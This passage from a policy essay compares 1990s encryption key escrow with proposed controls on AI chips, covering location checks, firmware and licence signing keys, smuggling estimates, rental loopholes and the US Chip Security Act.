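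The cryptographer Eran Tromer found a more specific problem. A criminal who has stolen a phone could build a second phone that displays the stolen one's encrypted passcode, and arrange for the police to seize it. The police would get the passcode from the manufacturer and type it into the fake phone, which would send it to the criminal. Frankel and Yung's attack with borrowed LEAFs exploited a similar weakness, since in both cases nothing tied the encrypted secret to the device that presented it. A designer could try to add that tie, but the scheme would then also depend on criminals being unable to extract the phones' identity keys. Tromer could find the problem only because Ozzie had published enough detail, which supports the demand for a specification.

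Also in 2018, a committee of the US National Academies published eight questions for judging any access proposal. They cover the proposal's effectiveness, its effects on security, civil liberties and commerce, its cost, its fit with existing law, its international consequences and its oversight. The committee took no position on whether governments should require access. Some commentators read its report as showing that secure access was feasible. Susan Landau, who served on the committee and helped write *Keys Under Doormats*, objected that the report contained no such finding.

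A group convened by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace went a little further in 2019. It included former security officials as well as Landau and Ronald Rivest, another of the 2015 authors. The group suggested that the two camps stop arguing about encryption in general and ask whether any design could safely open phones in police custody. In a safe design, for instance, a tool for opening one phone should not work on others. The group endorsed no design and accepted that there might not be a suitable one.

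This narrower aim removes much of the danger. Someone who stole the key from Ozzie's vault could not listen in on a whole country, because they would need physical possession of each phone. But a thief, a corrupt official or a foreign border guard with the key could use it on any phone of that make they got hold of. Flaws would also be hard to correct, because repairing security hardware already in use is expensive and often infeasible, as Abelson and colleagues warn.

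Requiring physical possession of AI chips would allow on-site inspection without allowing remote control. An auditor would have to plug a laptop into each server, so they couldn't affect a million chips in an afternoon.

### What a thief gets from each secret

In their 1997 report, Abelson and colleagues distinguish keys that decrypt from keys that only sign, a distinction that matters more for AI chips than for telephones. A certification authority, which vouches for other people's public keys, relies on a signing key. If that key is stolen, the only direct damage is that the thief can forge certificates, whereas the theft of a recovery agent's decryption keys may expose every customer's secrets. They add that an owner who loses a signing key can normally revoke it and get a new one with the same privileges.

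The proposed chip controls rely almost entirely on signing keys. The table compares the main secrets, assuming each system works as its designers describe.

| Secret | What a thief gains | Are past data exposed? | Can the key be replaced? | Who is harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escrowed decryption key | The content of every message it protects | Yes, if anyone recorded them | Only to protect future messages; with Clipper this meant a new chip | Users and the people they talk to |
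| Chip attestation key | The ability to pose as that chip | No | The verifier can reject the old key, but a chip with only one built-in key can't get another | The regulator, the chip's owner, and customers who rely on attestation |
| Location records | A list of where chips are and who has them | Yes, past locations, but not what the chips computed | There is no key to replace, and nobody can make the list secret again | Owners, especially those with sensitive sites |
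| Licence-signing key | Licences for smuggled chips, and perhaps a way to block other people's | No | Only if chips can accept a new public key | The regulator, and owners if the thief blocks their licences |
| Firmware signing key | The ability to change what chips do, after getting the new firmware onto them | Not directly, but altered firmware could copy whatever the chip processes next | Only if chips can accept a new public key | Every owner of that kind of chip |

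An attestation key identifies one chip, so a smuggler with 10,000 chips would need to extract 10,000 keys to disguise them all. The manufacturer's master key, which is used to certify the individual keys, would be far more useful to steal, because the thief could create as many genuine-looking chip identities as needed. Customers could also be harmed, because some send confidential data only to a chip that proves it is genuine and is running approved software, and a convincing imitation could collect that data. The 2015 report mentions a comparable theft in 2011, when attackers stole the starting keys for the security company RSA's login tokens, small devices that prove a user's identity.

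The firmware signing key is the most dangerous item in the table after an escrowed decryption key, and in some respects it is worse. A thief could sign firmware that leaks a customer's model, reports false usage or permanently disables the chip, but would still have to deliver it by breaking into the owner's server or the manufacturer's update service. Attackers have used stolen signing keys before. Abelson and colleagues note that the malware Stuxnet and Duqu 2 relied on keys issued to legitimate companies. In 2022 the hacking group Lapsus$ stole two of Nvidia's code-signing certificates, which were for Windows programs rather than AI chip firmware, and criminals used them to pass off malware as Nvidia software.

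But Nvidia already has firmware and attestation keys and would keep them even if Congress rejected every proposed control. New rules would add only the location records and, if a government required operating licences, the licence-signing key. Reber's post doesn't distinguish between the existing secrets and the new ones. A new control could still make the existing keys more attractive to thieves, since smugglers currently have little reason to steal an attestation key.

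Whether anyone can replace a stolen signing key depends on how chips store the matching public key. Ansari describes a design by Petrie in which the factory writes the public key permanently into the chip's memory. This would prevent a repeat of the Juniper attack on finished chips, because an intruder could not substitute another key. But the authorities could not replace the key after a theft either, so the chips would accept the thief's licences for as long as they worked. A factory could install several public keys and let chips retire a compromised one, but the command to retire a key would need its own protection, or an attacker could retire all of them.

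### Why location checks carry little of the escrow risk

A timing check asks a chip to sign a random number, and neither the number nor the signature has any use after the landmark server has checked the signature. Nobody has to store a key that opens customers' data, so the customers' own encryption can keep its forward secrecy. Someone who recorded every check for ten years and then stole the chip's key could not decrypt anything, because the checks contain no private data.

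The check also avoids the conditions that made key recovery difficult. It can run openly, so the owner can watch for unusual requests, whereas escrow had to work without the user noticing. A regulator can wait days for a location instead of needing an answer within two hours, as police did with key recovery. One operator could run the landmarks without having to identify 17,000 agencies.

Attackers could still deceive the regulator. Suppose a smuggler moves a chip from Malaysia to Shanghai and bribes someone to falsify the times at one Malaysian landmark. That landmark reports a reply within 5 ms, which would put the chip within 750 km even if the signal travelled at the full speed of light. Slower replies at the other landmarks would not contradict that report. A landmark near Shanghai could expose the lie, if the operator thought to use it.

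The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues that if manufacturers sell the same chips at home and abroad, an adversary who finds a flaw in the location-checking mechanism might learn where chips are in government, military and infrastructure systems. The 2026 text of the Act exempts chips inside the United States, which answers part of this objection, but chips in allied countries would still be exposed. The exemption would also protect American sites less well if manufacturers put the same firmware in every chip and only switched off the check at home. Vodafone's wiretapping function was dormant in the same way, and nobody was monitoring it.

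Most large data centres are hard to hide, so a leaked address would often reveal little. A list of chips that officials suspected were smuggled would be more valuable, since smugglers could use it to move their stock before inspectors arrived. The spies who read Google's surveillance database were probably looking for the same kind of warning. An operator could limit the damage from a leak by deleting old readings and keeping its suspicions separate from the register of chips.

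The 1997 argument's point about complexity applies most directly. A location check adds software that receives messages from the internet, and a bug in it could let an attacker into the server. In the published outline, the server's ordinary processor handles those messages, so a successful attacker might reach the customer's data without stealing any key. Companies accept a similar risk with every remote-management program they install. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund claims that the check adds no new hardware vulnerability, but even if that is correct, it does not cover flaws in the software.

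### From stolen secrets to stopped chips

Remote disablement need not expose private data, but it creates a danger that key escrow did not. If an operating-licence service fails for long enough, every chip that depends on it stops working. Clipper phones would have kept working even if the escrow agents had lost all their keys.

An attacker could cause this without stealing anything, by keeping the licence servers offline until the licences ran out. Thirty-day licences might allow 10 days' grace, which would help against an ordinary cyberattack but perhaps not in a war. A rival state whose own chips needed no licences would have a reason to attempt such an attack.

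A thief with the licence-signing key might be able to disable chips quickly. In O'Gara and colleagues' scheme, each new licence must have a higher number than the last, so the thief could sign a licence with the highest possible number and a life of one minute. Any chip that accepted it would stop a minute later and then reject every genuine licence, because none could have a higher number. The thief would have to get the false licence to each chip, but could do so by breaking into the service that distributes licences. Designers could prevent this attack by making chips refuse large jumps in the numbering. A published specification would let outsiders check details like this.

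Licences also bring back part of the problem the 1997 report identified, because the key must be both well guarded and constantly in use. If a million chips each renew every 20 days, the authority must sign 50,000 licences a day. Renewals are more predictable than police requests, so staff could sign a week's licences at a time on a machine with no internet connection. They could also keep a copy of the key at a second site in case the first burned down, though this would give thieves another target.

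The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that an attacker could use a mandated kill switch to disable all American semiconductors, and that people could die if the chips were running health care or other critical services without a backup. "All" is an exaggeration, because the Act covers only advanced chips and its later versions do not direct anyone to require a kill switch. The point about backups is sound, because a hospital whose AI service depends on licensed chips would need another way to keep working even if its own licence were valid.

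Abelson and colleagues compared mandatory access to encrypted data with a rule that all aeroplanes must be controllable from the ground. Such a rule might help in a hijacking, but it is so complex and risky that few people take it seriously. The comparison fits remote disablement better than escrow, since an attacker who took over the ground controls could bring down many aircraft at once.

In one respect, an outage is less harmful than a wiretap. Everyone notices an outage, and engineers can restart chips that have merely paused. The victims in Athens didn't know about the wiretaps for months, and nobody can make a stolen conversation private again. The harm from an outage also depends on what a chip does when its licence lapses. A chip that slows down or keeps running approved models can go on serving a hospital during an attack, while one that burns out its own fuses can't be restored.

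## Can the people under control get round it?

In 1994, a criminal could keep the police from reading a message by encrypting it with another program before sending it through a Clipper device. This did not require forging a LEAF, as Blaze had done. The LEAF would be genuine and the escrow agents would release the key, but when the police decrypted the message they would find a second layer of encryption, whose key the agents did not have. The police could not detect this without the unit key, because the message looked like any other Clipper traffic.

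### Encryption that anyone could copy

Other encryption programs were easy to find. In 1991, two years before the White House announced Clipper, the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email and files. Copies soon spread abroad over the internet. US law treated strong encryption as a munition, and federal investigators spent three years looking into whether Zimmermann had exported PGP illegally before dropping the case in January 1996. During the investigation, MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book. The export rules covered software but not books, and in 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned the printed code of a later version and rebuilt the program from it.

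Companies outside the United States sold encryption too. In 1999 Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 foreign products from 35 countries, at least 167 of which used strong ciphers. The count doesn't show how good the rest were or how many people used them. But an evader and the person at the other end each needed only one good program. Copying it cost nothing, and a ban in one country had no effect on copies in another.

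Escrow could still have caught careless criminals, who use whatever their telephone provides, and NIST had more or less accepted that it would catch only them. But the police most wanted to hear the calls of organised criminals and foreign spies, who also had the most reason to take the extra step.

### Chips that nobody can download

A Chinese company that stole the complete design of Nvidia's newest chip would still need a factory that could make it. The best process at SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, fits about half as many transistors into a square millimetre as the Taiwanese process Nvidia uses, according to the research group Epoch AI. US export controls keep SMIC from buying the most advanced machines for printing circuits, and Epoch AI does not expect Chinese equivalents until after 2030.

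China makes its own AI chips, and no American mechanism will be in them. Huawei's most powerful chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the arithmetic speed of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Huawei will make 1.5 million chips, with the same total speed on paper as 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia will make 5.9 million, equivalent to 23 million H100s. By this measure, Huawei's output would be less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's, or 6 per cent at the extremes of the estimate.

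Huawei is mainly short of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to the processor. Much of its supply has come from foreign stockpiles and smuggling. If it used only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. The Chinese substitute for Nvidia's chips has therefore depended partly on foreign supplies that export controls also restrict, which was never true of foreign encryption software.

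Huawei's output is a small share of Nvidia's, but it is still a lot of computing. In the earlier example, 10,000 H100s took 289 days to perform 10^26 operations. At that rate, 880,000 H100-equivalents would take a little over three days. In practice many owners will share Huawei's chips, and its less mature software uses them less efficiently. But China can train large models even if every control on Nvidia's chips works perfectly, so the controls can only limit how much it trains.

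Chinese developers have preferred American chips when they could get them. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) found that, of 22 notable models developed entirely in China whose training hardware was public, only two had used Chinese chips. That count is from early 2025, before the Ascend 950. The preference for American chips explains why anyone would pay to smuggle them, whereas nobody in 1994 had to smuggle a Clipper phone to get good encryption.

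### Millions of chips without the mechanism

Chips already sold are another substitute. By October 2025, Nvidia had shipped 4 million chips of the H100's generation and 3 million of the next, Blackwell, according to company figures cited by Epoch AI. The Decoder reported in *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* that the world's stock of AI chips from all the main designers had passed 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026.

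The stock of chips without a mechanism will grow before any mandate takes effect. The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a mechanism on exported chips. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blogger's reading of the bill, notes that an earlier version allowed 180 days. If Congress passed the bill in December 2026, chips could leave the United States without a mechanism until December 2027.

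Most existing chips are in places where smugglers would struggle to get them. Epoch AI's regularly updated *AI chips* dataset shows that 72 per cent of the computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world total at the end of 2025. Those companies need the chips themselves and have a lot to lose from a smuggling case.

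Old chips also matter less each year, because the computing power sold each quarter has been growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If that continued and every old chip kept running, today's chips would provide 40 per cent of total computing power after one year, 16 per cent after two and 6 per cent after three. Some old chips could also get the mechanism after they are sold, since the H100 prototype needed no new hardware, but their owners would have to install the software, and the owner of a chip already in Shanghai has no reason to do so.

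### The chip is in the owner's hands

Clipper put the government's control inside a device owned by the person it was meant to control, and Blaze exploited that. A control on an AI chip would also be in the hands of the person it is meant to stop, and a smuggler who could resell the chip for tens of thousands of dollars has good reason to spend time getting round it.

How much a smuggler gains by tampering depends on the control. A location check doesn't stop a chip from working, so a smuggler who has moved chips to Shanghai can ignore the landmark's messages. The shell company that bought the chips may already have vanished. Tampering would help mainly a smuggler who wanted to appear compliant and keep buying. An operating licence gives a stronger motive to tamper, because the chip stops or slows down without it.

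Researchers with physical access to the hardware have defeated some commercial attestation systems, so a valid signature from a chip in an adversary's possession is not conclusive. Scher and Thiergart argue that inspectors in the data centre, with cameras to watch the chips between visits, can often make up for technical protection that isn't ready.

A defence can be worthwhile without being unbreakable if defeating it costs a smuggler more than they stand to gain. Epoch AI puts the price of Nvidia's B300 at roughly $40,000, and its *Diversion and resale* (2026) reports that smuggled hardware can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. The smuggler's margin is then $20,000 to $40,000 a chip, before the cost of transport and middlemen. Keys unique to each chip raise the cost of defeating the defence, as does a tamper-resistant enclosure that ruins the chip if someone tampers with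 it. A smuggler would break even after destroying a third of the chips at the lower resale price, or half at the higher price. A government that wanted the chips for its armed forces might accept those losses.

Seals on a server leave evidence of tampering but don't prevent it, and an inspector still has to visit at the right time. One broker's order for 2,400 chips, worth $120 million, was large enough to trigger an on-site inspection by Nvidia's staff, yet Epoch AI still counts those chips among the ones diverted to China. A visit on installation day can't show what happens to the chips the following month. An owner who knows the date of an inspection can also remove anything incriminating beforehand. Rehman makes a related criticism of the Chip Security Act, which lists "periodic" audits as one acceptable mechanism without requiring them to be random or at short notice.

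The bill would also require companies to report evidence of tampering, and any chip whose mechanism still cannot confirm, after a reasonable time for repairs, that the chip has not been diverted. Clipper had no equivalent, because a forged LEAF did not show whose chip had sent it. A register of AI chips would at least show who bought a missing chip.

### Renting the chips and leaving them where they are

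A Chinese company can avoid all of this by renting chips that stay abroad. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) describes how Megaspeed, a Singaporean company with close ties to China, bought Nvidia servers, put them in data centres in Southeast Asia and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. This was generally legal as long as neither the owner of the chips nor its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China. Every chip used this way would pass a location check. The customer can train a model in Malaysia and copy the weights home, because they are a file that can cross borders as easily as PGP did.

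Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. It can be hard to tell from a model which kind was used. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reported that researchers had found traces of restricted chips in Chinese models, but such traces don't show which country the chips were in.

BIS announced *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) on 15 November 2026, and the rule took effect four days later. It requires an export licence for advanced chips, wherever they are going, if the exporter knows that a data centre will use them to provide a significant volume of computing to companies headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The same applies to computing for companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places.

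Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million units of total processing performance. That measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 2,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so

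2,000 × 8 = 16,000 units per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 chips

At the earlier rate, 750 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, so the threshold is far below the size of a frontier training cluster. The threshold also applies to the combined total of "linked" data centres, sites that share work and data as a single system. A customer might still rent 700 chips from each of fifteen unrelated providers and connect them with its own software. It is unclear whether the rule would treat those sites as linked, or whether any provider would know about the others.

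Under the rule, a data centre also needs a licence if it starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold after receiving its chips. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one. BIS will decide applications case by case. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers, because it does not consider them the same threat. Whether the exemption applies depends on what the chips are computing, which cannot be established from a location check or a sales contract.

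BIS now also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter files reports.

All of this relies on sellers and data centres finding out who their customers are and who owns them. Grunewald notes that in most of the alleged smuggling cases, a little-known company ordered far more chips than it had any clear use for and still received them.

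### How many chips get through

CNAS estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024, but said the number could be from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, extended the estimate to 2025, and Epoch AI has since made its own. The ranges below are the 90 per cent intervals that Epoch AI reports for all three estimates.

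| Estimate | Period | Middle figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

Epoch AI's middle figure would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China, and its highest would be more than half. Neither includes rented chips.

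Epoch AI estimated the number of chips smuggled into China in two ways. It first added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases, which gave a central estimate of 530,000. It also estimated the number of sellers in China's grey market and how much each one sold, which gave 700,000.

Most of the uncertainty about how many chips are smuggled comes from not knowing what share is detected. If investigators had found 100,000 smuggled chips, the true total would be 125,000 at a detection rate of 80 per cent and a million at 10 per cent. Epoch AI considers detection rates from 10 to 80 per cent plausible. Its middle value of about 25 per cent draws on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, since nobody has measured the rate for chips.

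The agreement between the three estimates is weaker support than it looks, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method for its grey-market calculation. Customs records are more independent. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Customs records often disagree for innocent reasons, but this is a large gap on a known smuggling route. Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, used Chinese government records as well as trade data and found that universities were also acquiring restricted chips.

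In the largest prosecution, US prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro, an American server manufacturer, in March 2026 with smuggling servers to China. The indictment alleges that the defendants sent $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company, but it traces only $510 million worth to China. In Singapore, the chief executive of Aperia, a cloud company, has pleaded not guilty to charges over an alleged smuggling operation that Epoch AI estimates involved about 10,000 chips. The firmest case is a much smaller one, a plea deal involving a company called Hao Global that covers 1,776 H100-equivalents investigators believe reached China.

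Megaspeed is under investigation and denies smuggling. It had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 when it audited the company. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips. But according to Grunewald, two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told Bloomberg they did not have Megaspeed's servers. A location check could have quickly settled much of this dispute for chips that were switched on and connected, but not for chips still in a warehouse.

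### What partial detection is worth

Discovering that a suspect was using PGP to evade key escrow gained police very little, because they still couldn't read the messages. One person with one program could defeat escrow completely, whereas smuggling one AI chip achieves almost nothing because a frontier training run needs thousands of chips working together for weeks.

Super Micro and Megaspeed account for about 252,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents on Epoch AI's list of cases, or 89 per cent. At the other end, a student carried six chips. Even the broker's 2,400 chips, if they were H100s, would have needed more than three years to perform 10^26 operations. If smuggling as a whole is as concentrated as the list, authorities could stop most of it by catching a few big operations. It is probably less concentrated, since big operations are easier to notice and reporters have found dozens of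 small dealers. Nvidia's later count, if it is right, would also remove most of Megaspeed's share.

Large losses are easy to find by sampling. Suppose that 50,000 of Megaspeed's 136,000 chips really had gone to China. An inspector who picked ten serial numbers at random and asked to see those chips would almost certainly have found at least one missing:

1 − (86,000 ÷ 136,000)^10 ≈ 0.99

If 1 per cent of the chips were missing, an inspector would need to ask to see about 300 to have a 95 per cent chance of noticing. This works only if the owner can't predict which chips the inspector will choose or pass off one chip as another. Attestation can also guard against such substitution. Inspections need funding too. CNAS calculated that smugglers probably made about $140 million from three reported cases, while BIS had about $55 million a year to enforce all its export controls.

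CSET's Feldgoise told Tavenner that preventing all smuggling "would be impossible" and that the aim is to disrupt large rings. Feldgoise also said that nobody can know how much smuggling the extra cost would deter. On Epoch AI's middle estimate, halving chip smuggling into China in 2024 and 2025 would have left the country with about a sixth less computing power if the buyers had found no substitutes. Some would have rented chips abroad or bought more from Huawei, so the real effect would have been smaller.

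Timing weakens the argument from scale. The hardware in the Super Micro case, about 141,000 H100-equivalents if all of it reached China, could have completed a training run of 10^26 operations in three weeks. If investigators took a year to find the hardware, they would be too late to stop that run, though they could still prevent the next shipment. An operating licence could stop the chips sooner, but it would carry the risks of remote disablement.

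Scher and Thiergart warn that as developers get better at training a model across several sites, an evader could also spread a large run over many clusters of perhaps 5,000 chips. Inspectors would then have to watch fairly small data centres as well as the largest ones. For now, though, the evader has to keep up with developers who can build openly. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that pace continues, a hidden cluster that matched the largest data centre today would have a quarter of the capacity of the largest one in fourteen months.

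## Can the holder of the control be kept within its limits?

Officials or companies that lawfully hold a control can misuse it just by changing their minds about how to use it, whereas a thief would first have to break in. With Clipper, users had to trust the government to follow its own rules about when it could combine the two parts of a key.

### Who answered for the Clipper keys

Both escrow agents, NIST and the Treasury division, belonged to the executive branch, as did the FBI agents and government lawyers who would request keys in a federal case. Splitting each key protected users from one dishonest officer, but not from an instruction by the president, to whom both escrow agents reported. The escrow agents also relied on the investigators' certification and did not need to see the judge's order.

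In *The Metaphor Is the Key* (1995), Michael Froomkin, a law professor at the University of Miami, examined the escrow system's legal protections. No statute governed the system. Its rules were procedures that the Attorney General had issued in February 1994 and could rewrite. Under their own terms, they "do not create, and are not intended to create, any substantive rights" for people under surveillance. If officials broke the procedures, a defendant could not use that to keep the recorded calls out of a trial. Wiretap law still made it a crime to listen to calls without authority, but Froomkin concluded that users would have little recourse if an agent wrongly released a key.

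The administration partly conceded the point in July 1994, when Gore wrote to Representative Maria Cantwell that a future system should have audits and allow private escrow agents, and that anyone holding keys should be "strictly liable" for releasing them without legal authority. The two agencies that held the Clipper keys were never subject to such a rule.

### The ban that officials denied planning

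In August 1995 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, obtained FBI documents through a freedom-of-information request. One was from February 1993, two months before the White House announced Clipper. It said that technical solutions would work only if every encryption product included them, which would require "legislation mandating the use of Government-approved encryption products". Yet in May 1994 Assistant Attorney General Jo Ann Harris told a Senate subcommittee that the administration had "absolutely no intention of mandating private use of a particular kind of cryptography".

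Both statements could have been sincere, since the FBI was judging what would work and Harris was describing the administration's policy. The White House had also said on the first day that it would consider legal restrictions in a wider review. But the FBI kept pressing for them. In September 1997 the House Intelligence Committee approved a bill that would have banned the sale of encryption products from 2000 unless they gave the police immediate access. The full House never voted on it. In *Clipper (The Escrowed Encryption Standard)*, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology course page, Abelson, Fischer and Costello (2005) blame the FBI's plans for a lasting "atmosphere of distrust" in the encryption debate.

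The FBI was right that voluntary key escrow could not catch people who used other encryption, which was an argument for making escrow mandatory. Chip controls could create similar pressure to expand them. If location checks showed that thousands of missing chips were still running in China, officials would have a good argument for adding a way to switch chips off. They could seek that power in 2028 even if everyone who promised in 2026 not to seek it had been sincere.

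### How a wiretap law reached the internet

The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), which Congress passed in October 1994, required telephone companies to build networks that police with a court order could tap. It excluded "information services", and the House committee's report on the bill gave internet providers as an example. In March 2004 the Justice Department, the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to apply the law to broadband and internet calls. The FCC agreed in August 2005 and gave providers until May 2007 to comply. A federal appeals court upheld the decision two to one.

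The FCC made this extension without a vote in Congress, relying on a clause in the 1994 law that let it cover services that had replaced a substantial portion of local telephone service. The police had a reasonable case, because a law confined to old telephone lines would have become less useful as callers moved online. But companies that had taken the exclusion as a promise learned that it depended on a definition a regulator could reinterpret.

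Another limit in CALEA has lasted. A carrier does not have to decrypt a customer's messages unless it supplied the encryption and has the information needed to undo it. The law states this directly and has no clause that lets the FCC extend the duty. When the FBI wanted more, it had to ask Congress or go to court.

### Apple's signature

In December 2015 two attackers killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, and the FBI recovered an iPhone that one of them had used for work. Investigators feared that it would make its data unreadable after ten wrong passcodes. On 16 February 2016 a magistrate judge ordered Apple to produce software that would turn off this protection, remove the delays between guesses and let the FBI enter guesses electronically. An iPhone takes about 80 milliseconds to test a passcode, so the FBI could then have tried every four-digit or six-digit code in

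10,000 × 0.08 seconds = 800 seconds ≈ 13 minutes

1,000,000 × 0.08 seconds = 80,000 seconds ≈ 22 hours

The FBI needed Apple's help because an iPhone runs only system software that Apple has signed. Apple estimated that helping would take six to ten employees two to four weeks. The Justice Department replied in March that Apple could hand over its source code and signing key instead if it preferred.

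The order required the software to contain the phone's unique identifier and work on no other phone. This was a sound technical limit, since changing the identifier would have invalidated Apple's signature. Apple was more worried about further orders, since the Manhattan district attorney already had 175 locked iPhones. Apple also argued that the court lacked authority because the order rested on the All Writs Act of 1789, a general law that lets courts issue orders to make their decisions effective, and that forcing a company to write and sign code violated its freedom of speech.

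A magistrate judge in Brooklyn accepted the argument about authority on 29 February and refused a similar order in a drug case. The San Bernardino judge had issued the order before hearing from Apple. The government withdrew its request on 28 March, after an outside party opened the phone. No appeals court decided whether the government could compel Apple's signature.

### What a chipmaker's promise covers

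Before the dispute, Apple had no tool for opening a locked iPhone of that model, but it had the signing key and the engineers to make one. Any company that holds a firmware signing key has a similar latent power over its devices. Nvidia, for example, could sign firmware that slowed or stopped an AI chip, or reported on its work.

Nvidia has already shown how much its software can change a product. In 2021 it sold a graphics card, the RTX 3060, with a limit on cryptocurrency mining that relied partly on the card's driver, the program a computer uses to control the card. Nvidia then released a test version of the driver that accidentally removed the limit.

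Reber's assurance that Nvidia's chips have no kill switch therefore covers only the chips as they are now. A court, Congress or a new chief executive could change what firmware the company signs next year. Customers have some protection because they decide when to install an update, but they need updates to fix security flaws, and new chips arrive with whatever firmware Nvidia has chosen.

A chip could instead require two signatures on new firmware, one from the manufacturer and one from the owner. Even if a court compelled Nvidia to sign, the firmware would not run without the owner's signature. This would protect honest owners, but it would also make it harder to add controls to chips already sold, because a smuggler could refuse to sign too.

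Nvidia has also expanded a control without any new law. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, writes that foreign cloud companies must use Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software, which was once optional, to prove where their chips are. Stanciuc also writes that a new head of compliance will report to Nvidia's chief executive and board. Martin adds that the company is forming a team for national security and "global intelligence".

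Nvidia reportedly also demands lists of these companies' customers, with each customer's computing needs, before it allocates any chips. Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, attributes this to the technology publication The Information and notes that Nvidia has not published the requirements. A cloud company that objects can buy other chips or go without, but it gets no public hearing, as there normally would be before Congress or a regulator imposed such a rule.

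### What the Chip Security Act allows

U.S. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the House version of the Act in May 2025 as a companion to the Senate bill. The latest full text is an amendment he offered in the House in June 2026. Leaders have agreed to attach the Act to the annual defence bill, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, and Congress may change the text again before it passes that bill.

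| Subject | May 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First requirement | Location verification on every covered chip | Any approved way to show that a chip has not reached a forbidden destination, including audits |
| Disabling chips | No limiting clause | Nothing directs the Secretary of Commerce to require it |
| Purposes of further mechanisms | Include any national security or foreign policy aim the Secretary considers appropriate | Mainly compliance with export law, detecting diversion and protecting US technology leadership |
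| Adding mechanisms the Secretary finds appropriate | The Secretary "shall" require them | The Secretary "may" require them |
| Confidentiality | A priority when adding mechanisms | A priority, with cybersecurity, when studying and adding them |
| Who must supply data for the government's record | Holders of export licences | Anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding, overseeing or exporting the chips |

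Most of the changes narrow the Secretary's powers. Under the original text, an official could have justified almost any new mechanism as serving foreign policy. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), the July redraft that added the clause on kill switches, still included that purpose, but the 2026 list omits it.

The Act's clause on kill switches does not prohibit the Secretary from requiring one. *Action Alert* (2026), from FDD Action, a Washington advocacy group that backs the Act, nevertheless describes the clause as ensuring that required mechanisms do not affect how chips function.

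A future Secretary who wanted unlicensed chips to shut down could point to the Act's yearly studies of possible enhancements. The studies include any method the Secretary thinks appropriate for preventing "unauthorized use", and the Secretary can require the ones that seem suitable. Chipmakers would reply that the listed purposes concern detection and that the clause shows Congress did not want kill switches, and a court might agree. But another part of the same clause preserves the Secretary's other enforcement powers under export law, so the government could try to make a shutdown mechanism a condition of an export licence. Congress could settle most of this by stating that the Secretary "may not require" a kill switch under any law.

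Some of the Act's definitions are as flexible as the one that let the FCC extend CALEA. The Act covers products that are "functionally equivalent or substantially similar" to the listed chips, and the Secretary can add any country to the destinations of concern. But the Secretary must also keep updating the definition of covered products so that it includes only those for data centres, which would make it hard for a regulator to extend it to home computers.

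### Where the location data go

A company could keep the timing measurements and report to BIS only when a check failed, because the Act does not require every measurement to go to the government. But the Secretary could still demand information for the government's record of chips and their end-users, and under the 2026 text could demand it from data-centre operators as well as exporters.

Neither text limits how long the government may keep this record or restricts its use to export enforcement. The 2026 text does apply the confidentiality rule in existing export law, which protects companies' licensing information and investigators' evidence from public disclosure unless the Secretary decides that release is in the national interest. The rule mainly keeps information from competitors and journalists, and it requires officials to share evidence with other agencies that enforce the export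 laws.

People are already suggesting other uses for the record. Rehman, who supports the Act, wants the record to be compulsory partly because it could help verify a future treaty on AI. That may be a good reason to keep the record, but the Act does not give it.

### Foster's plan to stop chips from booting

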